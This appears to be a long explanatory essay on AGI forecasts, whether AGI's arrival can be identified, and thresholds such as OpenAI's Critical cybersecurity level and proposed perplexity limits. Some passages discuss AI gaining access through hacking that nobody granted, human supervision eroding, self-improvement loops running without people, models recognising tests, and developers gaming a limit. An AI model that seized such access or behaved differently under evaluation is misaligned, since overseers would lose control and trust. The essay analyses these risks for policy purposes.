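One person could hold several of these views at once, because they concern different events. She might expect AI to take over AI research in 2028, a robot to assemble Metaculus's model car in 2033, and machines to become cheaper than people at every physical task in 2042. She would first have to convert any conditional forecasts into overall probabilities. Suppose she gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and gives a 30 per cent chance to a slowdown that rules it out. Her overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent.

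Conversion doesn't remove the largest disagreement. AI Futures gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. The institute's experts give only about a 40 per cent chance that AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals by 2050, even though that standard is easier in most respects. The panel's need to agree might explain a few years of the gap, and the news between May and November might explain a few more. The rest is a dispute about how quickly AI will improve.

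### How earlier forecasts have scored

Nobody can yet say who forecasts AGI well, because no AGI forecast has come true and most can't be proved wrong for years. Sarma and colleagues consider this lack of resolved forecasts a basic weakness of the field. The best substitute is forecasters' record on shorter-term questions.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasts for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best model to score about 13 per cent in June 2022, but it scored about 50 per cent. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance. OpenAI and Google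 DeepMind announced gold-level results in July 2025. After later results on other benchmarks, the institute said that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50 per cent to every question gets 0.25. On the olympiad question, the experts score (1 − 0.086)², or 0.84, and the superforecasters score 0.95. One miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 2.3 per cent chance do sometimes happen, but repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence.

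Progress in 2025 was roughly 65 to 75 per cent as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, according to its authors' own comparison. In the scenario, an AI that can replace the best programmers arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At the slower pace, it would arrive between about November 2027 and March 2028. That is a fairly small error for a scenario that its authors described as faster than most of them expected.

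By November 2026 the same group calculated that AI's speed-up of research was about five months ahead of the scenario. Both results can be right, because the first compares benchmark scores and other measures from 2025, while the second compares only the speed-up of research and depends on METR's estimate. The AI Futures Project also says that *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, "held up well". This is the group's own judgement, though many readers agree with it.

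Experts' dates for benchmark results have usually been too late, while company leaders' dates for changes in how people work, such as Amodei's for code, have been too early even when the leaders were right about the direction. AGI depends on both, so neither record shows how to correct a date for it. Altman's forecast can be checked at the end of December 2026, and AI Futures' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher a year later. If a deliberate slowdown comes first, no one will learn whether the second forecast was right.

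## Whether reaching AGI would be an identifiable event

A forecast that AGI will arrive by 2027 or 2050 assumes that people will be able to tell when it has. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think they won't. In May 2025, weeks after some commentators had called OpenAI's model o3 a kind of AGI, they published "AGI is not a milestone" in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They argue that AGI has no clear threshold and would change little on the day it arrived, so businesses and governments have no reason to act when a company announces it. The launch of GPT-6 Astra sixteen months later was nearly a test case for their argument.

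### An explosion and a model launch

Narayanan and Kapoor think the arrival of AGI would be less obvious and less sudden than that of the nuclear bomb. They begin with the Manhattan Project because many people talk about AGI as if it were a bomb that one country or company will build first. The bomb was a clear milestone because nobody could doubt that the test had succeeded, and because its effects were immediate. It helped end the Second World War quickly and changed relations between states.

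No advance in AI so far has been as unmistakable as an explosion. People who believe AGI already exists disagree by years about when it arrived.

| AGI arrived with | According to |
|---|---|
| The first large language models | Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, in 2023 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Elon Musk, in his 2024 lawsuit |
| o3 (April 2025) | The economist Tyler Cowen |
| Agents that work for long periods (early 2026) | The investment firm Sequoia Capital |
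| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Jensen Huang of Nvidia |

The Sequoia claim comes from a white paper quoted by treeofwoe in *Well, That Happened Fast*. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, took a middle position on o3, calling it a "jagged AGI" that beats people at some tasks and fails at others they find easy. Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, accepts that AGI exists but thinks nobody will ever know exactly when it arrived.

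Nobody can name the day a child becomes an adult, so the law picks the eighteenth birthday. This works because everyone has a date of birth and few people gain much by disputing the cutoff. AGI has no such date to count from, and companies have a lot to gain from the choice of definition. Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts. These are terms from art, politics and morality that include a value judgement, so competent people keep disagreeing about them however much evidence they share. If AGI is such a concept, better models won't settle whether it has arrived.

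But governments act on nuclear weapons before one explodes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks how much uranium a country has enriched, and treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one bomb. The comparison with nuclear weapons doesn't settle whether AI has a similar precursor that inspectors can measure before the event that worries people.

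### Slow diffusion and fast harm

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, as those of electricity and computing did. Firms have to develop products, train staff, reorganise their work and wait for laws to change. They note that even the Industrial Revolution brought average growth of less than 3 per cent a year, and that it mattered because this growth lasted for decades. They also think people will adapt by moving to tasks that machines don't yet do. In July 2026 Narayanan still expected the transformation to take decades, according to Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*.

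The weak effects on firms and employment so far are consistent with this, though they would also be weak if AI couldn't do most jobs yet. The argument is much less convincing for harm, because thousands of firms have to adopt AI for it to change accountancy, while a single group of criminals could use it to shut down a hospital's computers. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, lists automated cyberattacks and the spread of expertise in chemical and biological weapons among the risks that could emerge quickly, and warns that waiting until people understand such risks well could mean waiting too long.

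In December 2026 US security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in breaking encryption and in cybersecurity. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others joined the government in urging a rapid switch to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, reports this as a warning about what AI can do, but says the situation was not yet clear. If AI did contribute to these advances, the companies were responding to a specific ability long before it had spread through the economy, and without anyone deciding whether a system was AGI.

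Narayanan and Kapoor also estimate in the essay that Chinese companies are at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and they think nobody can keep AI methods secret for long. They conclude that being first brings little lasting advantage. But if they are right, the date of a new ability becomes more important. When a developer withholds a dangerous hacking ability, everyone else has perhaps a year to repair their software before another developer releases something similar, and organizations such as banks and hospitals need to know when that year starts.

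Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose resilience, which means preparing institutions to cope with harms that nobody predicted. Much of that preparation makes sense whenever AGI arrives. For example, good backups also protect a hospital against human criminals. But the date still matters to an official deciding whether to replace old systems over ten years or in a one-year emergency programme.

### Capability and power

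Narayanan and Kapoor think that fears of losing control of AI confuse capability with power. Capability is what a system can do when given a task, while power is its ability to change the world around it, which depends on what people connect it to. They find both in Dario Amodei's description of powerful AI. Proving an unsolved theorem is a capability, but ordering materials and giving people instructions require power, because a system can do them only if someone lets it. They argue that people can choose to keep AI as a supervised tool however capable it becomes.

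The distinction works well for an accountant's assistant. A bank can let the system prepare payments and require a person to approve each one, so even if the next version is twice as good at preparing payments, it still can't send any without approval.

Hacking is different from other capabilities because a system that is good enough at it can gain access, and therefore power, that nobody gave it. The people who design the system's environment then have to be better at security than the system is at breaking it, and they may not know whether they are.

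Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to have strong business reasons to supervise AI, and expect regulation to strengthen those reasons. But business reasons can also lead companies to supervise less. At the software company that He and colleagues followed, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as AI wrote more of the code, and managers saw no fall in quality that would have given them a reason to slow down. Supervision may weaken gradually like this at many companies without anyone choosing to give it up.

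Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, objects to OpenAI's similar assumption that AI can remain a mere tool. He thinks AI has already changed suddenly several times, and that today's reassuring trends could reverse as AI becomes more capable. The essay *Keep the Future Human* argues, like Narayanan and Kapoor, for keeping AI a tool, but it proposes controlling AI's development as well as its use. It calls on governments to close the "gates" to systems that are at once autonomous, general and smarter than people. That policy requires a recognisable point at which to stop, which Narayanan and Kapoor say doesn't exist.

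### Three ways to define AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor find a serious fault in each kind of existing definition of AGI, whether it is based on a system's impact, its internal workings or its behaviour in tests. These faults weaken the objection that a good definition would make AGI identifiable.

Narayanan and Kapoor think OpenAI's Charter definition, which is about impact, captures something important but describes the state of the world rather than a property of a machine. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They argue that society shouldn't and won't allow this, so the system can't do the whole job no matter how capable it is. A laboratory therefore can't test for this kind of AGI before release.

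Other researchers care whether a machine understands, reasons and learns as people do. Joscha Bach, like Goertzel an early advocate of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and have read far less, yet learn and reason better. Outsiders can't easily observe such qualities, and it has repeatedly turned out that machines can pass tests for them, such as the Turing test, without having them. AI could also transform the economy while lacking some of them.

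Definitions based on behaviour usually rely on benchmark scores, which developers can raise without making a system useful. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a more competent version of o3. If asked to play chess, it would download a chess program and use it to beat every human, although language models play badly on their own. Such a system could meet several definitions of AGI and still fail at many ordinary jobs.

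This argument makes a good case that no test could certify AGI on launch day, but a weaker one against thresholds in general. A driving test also measures behaviour in a controlled setting and predicts accidents imperfectly. It is still useful, partly because it covers only driving, whereas a test of AGI would have to cover nearly all human work. The driving test also works because the examiner doesn't gain if the candidate passes, and a candidate who fails doesn't get a licence.

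### The exception for self-improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor allow one large exception, recursive self-improvement. They doubt that AI research can speed up without limit, because it needs computing power, money and data from the real world, and because researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. But they admit they could be wrong, and that self-improvement might then have some abrupt effects even if diffusion stayed slow. They want early-warning systems for it, but add that definitions of AGI wouldn't provide the warning, since a system might be AGI and still far from improving itself, or close to improving itself without being AGI.

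Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a reason to take seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive abruptly in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on November 22, 2026. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. After it switched to a stronger underlying model, groundbreaking results came one after another. Pachocki thinks that research on pretraining could see a similar run of results as soon as 2027. He acknowledges that pretraining depends more on experiments than mathematics does, so a shortage of chips might slow progress.

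The two critics have not withdrawn their argument, but they have changed its emphasis. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that their framework would apply even if AI improved itself, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the system. They conceded only that parts of the framework might eventually need revision, further ahead than anyone can usefully plan.

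A year later Narayanan discussed Anthropic's estimates of how much of its research Claude led. He expected no sudden change even if AI did every task that someone could specify, because people would still do the hard-to-specify work of connecting the tasks. He thought this human bottleneck was good for safety. He thought human control could break down at "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), a loop in which AI develops its successors without people. He considered that loop a better target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence, though he still doubted that it would lead to superintelligence.

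Narayanan now has a milestone, a closed research loop, that comes during development, which is a larger concession than it looks. The 2025 guide holds that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, so policy should concentrate on deployment. But a closed research loop could run inside one company before anyone outside had used the resulting model.

The point at which people stop choosing the research goals at AI companies won't be easy to identify either. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), people still chose them in August 2026. If an AI system proposes fifty goals and a tired manager approves them all, it's hard to say whether a person is still choosing. But regulators could at least ask how many decisions people had made, how long they took and how often they said no.

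Anthropic's safety policy already defines a threshold for research, "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in a revised IPO filing in November that it "may imminently meet" that definition. Because investors can sue over such a filing, the warning deserves more weight than a remark at a product launch.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

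On September 3, 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, briefed journalists on GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces The New Stack's account of the briefing. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era".

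OpenAI therefore made no formal declaration, and *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reaches the same conclusion. Brockman thought that if people looked back in a couple of years and asked when AGI was created, the answer would be "about this time" and might be "about this model", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). On this point he is close to his critics Narayanan and Kapoor, who think that people can meaningfully call a system AGI only in retrospect, once its effects are known.

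Altman had used the same word in February, when he told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI, or was very close to it, and then explained that he had meant this as a spiritual statement, not a literal one. In July he said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", a term for the point at which technology changes so fast that nobody can foresee what comes next. Most people who use both terms expect AGI to come first, but in August he told TIME that OpenAI had not yet built AGI.

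Reactions to Brockman's remark depended on what people took AGI to mean. Huang, whose company sells chips to OpenAI, wrote that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize, which had just published Astra's record scores, declined to call Astra AGI, and Gary Marcus disputed that it was. Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. He doubts that a single test for AGI will ever exist. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to the Charter's definition because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward.

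Walsh's challenge is easy to check, and people who require AGI to have every human ability could use it to decide whether a system qualifies. It would be of little use to an employer, who may not mind if a system that does the accounts correctly fails at a children's game.

Information Age reports that Altman has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", and Siegler thinks Brockman used it for marketing. Its vagueness helps with marketing because customers can imagine whatever they find impressive and nobody can prove the claim false.

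Brockman's remark had no identifiable consequences beyond publicity. Microsoft's and Amazon's deals were the two known or reported to involve AGI, and by then no money in either still depended on reaching it. OpenAI didn't tie any new safety measure to the term.

This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a declaration of AGI calls for no action, but the claim is too broad, because whether people act on a declaration depends partly on the rules they have set. When the claim was published, a declaration could have changed Microsoft's rights and shifted OpenAI's finances by billions of dollars. Those consequences came from a contract between the two companies and ended when they changed it.

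### Whether governments need the word

Governments may still need a word for what they are preparing for, even if nobody can define it precisely. A legislator can ask a labour ministry for a plan for AGI years before anyone knows which test scores matter. If every company and agency used its own list of abilities instead, they might struggle to discuss the problem.

The start of a recession, too, may be identified only in retrospect. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research decides when US recessions begin, and it announced in December 2008 that one had started a year earlier. The announcement was useful to historians, but a government that had waited for it would have responded a year late. Some American unemployment programmes instead extend benefits when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level.

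The word "AGI" could be useful in the same way, for general planning and for looking back. Planning doesn't require a date of arrival. Bauschard, who writes about education, argues that a system could make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete without meeting every philosopher's definition. A school that changes its exams because students can have AI write their essays is responding to an ability it can observe.

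### A threshold that restricted a release

On September 1, two days before Brockman's briefing, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The company gave only a small group of vetted users access to the model's full hacking abilities.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes a Critical capability as one that creates an unprecedented route to severe harm. In the 2025 version, a model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. Models at the lower "High" level need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

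These restrictions depend on Astra's ability to hack, whether or not it is AGI. A system that could do all office work but not hack would face none of them. The argument about slow diffusion also doesn't apply to this threshold, because the threshold concerns what a few users could do with the model.

Its obvious fault is that OpenAI wrote the condition, judged whether its own model met it, and decided what to do. The judgement lost OpenAI some sales, so self-interest is unlikely to explain it in this case. A developer that expected to lose a whole product over the same result might judge differently, or change the policy first.

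### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI has since proposed thresholds for the whole industry. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, to be raised as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. For the first limit, this should mean showing that people can still monitor what the model is doing. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future.

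They want to set the limits using perplexity together with other evaluations. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the text has N tokens, then

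L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^L

L is the log-perplexity, the number OpenAI publishes. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always narrows the next token to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10, and one that predicts every token with certainty has a perplexity of 1. The last two columns assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
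|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.82 | 2.27 | 44% |
| The model behind the mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% |

Perplexity has advantages over the word AGI as a basis for limits. It is a number that developers already track and can see before they release a model. It also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a comment in which a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, made this point.

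But perplexity measures only what a model learns in pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same perplexity. METR's time horizon grew about 60-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out before GPT-5.2. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed all that progress.

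Scores from different developers are also hard to compare, because log-perplexity is averaged over tokens and developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file of code equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one model splits the file into 1,000 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.80. If the other splits it into 880, its log-perplexity is 0.91, the same as GPT-4's. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but developers would still have to agree on which text to use. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱*, Microsoft has measured MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's dataset, which suggests that other developers could do so if OpenAI let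 them.

A binding limit would also reverse developers' usual incentive to score well on tests. If a perplexity below 2 meant stopping work, a developer could train its model on less code, score worse on a test made of code, and keep working on everything else.

Some choices in any text are unpredictable, so perplexity has a minimum, but nobody knows what it is. If the minimum log-perplexity is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes three-eighths of the remaining avoidable error. If the minimum is 0.30, the same step removes about an eighth. Equal drops in log-perplexity could therefore mean very different gains in ability.

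The most serious problem is that a perplexity score doesn't show what a model can do. Pachocki says that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, and that he doesn't know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70. Twenty-five kilograms of enriched uranium makes a good threshold because physicists know what that amount can do. A perplexity limit is sensible, but it is set partly by guesswork.

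### Condition, assessor and consequence

A usable threshold needs a measurable condition, someone independent to measure it, and a consequence everyone knows in advance. The main candidates meet these requirements to different degrees.

| Threshold | Condition | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "AGI era" | None | OpenAI's president | Nothing |
| AGI clause, as of October 2025 | Confidential definition of AGI | A panel of experts | OpenAI's payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights end |
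| OpenAI's Critical level | Ability to attack well-defended systems | OpenAI | Stronger safeguards, restricted release |
| OpenAI's November 2026 proposal | Perplexity and other tests, at a level not yet set | Nobody named | Developers wait until they can show sufficient safeguards |
| Amodei's November 2026 proposal | Tests of new models | Public agencies or licensed testers | They can block training or release |

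OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify what would happen to a developer that broke a limit. OpenAI's earlier *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was firmer. It suggested that any project above a certain level of capability or computing power should answer to an international authority modelled on the IAEA, which could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Amodei's proposal, published a few hours before OpenAI's latest, is closer to the 2023 plan. Diario TI reports that he wants a law, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more capable model to build the next one. He also welcomed the perplexity measure.

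An independent assessor matters most when the consequence is expensive for the developer, because the developer then has the strongest reason to judge its own model leniently. The assessor also needs access, which METR had at Anthropic, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. A regulator could keep the same information confidential, but it would have to be able to act on it.

A good threshold for one danger might work like this invented example. Independent testers give a new model twenty copies of well-defended hospital and bank networks. If it breaks into at least five without help, the developer must limit access to vetted users for six months, and the operators of such networks get the details immediately so they can fix the weaknesses. Everyone knows the rule before the test, and applying it doesn't require deciding whether the model is AGI.

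Such a rule covers only dangers that someone has already imagined. Pachocki warns that the next models may have abilities that nobody is testing for, and that more of them will recognise when they are being tested. If a model improves sharply on a general measure such as perplexity, testers could spend longer on it and search more widely. Tests of particular abilities would determine what the developer may release.
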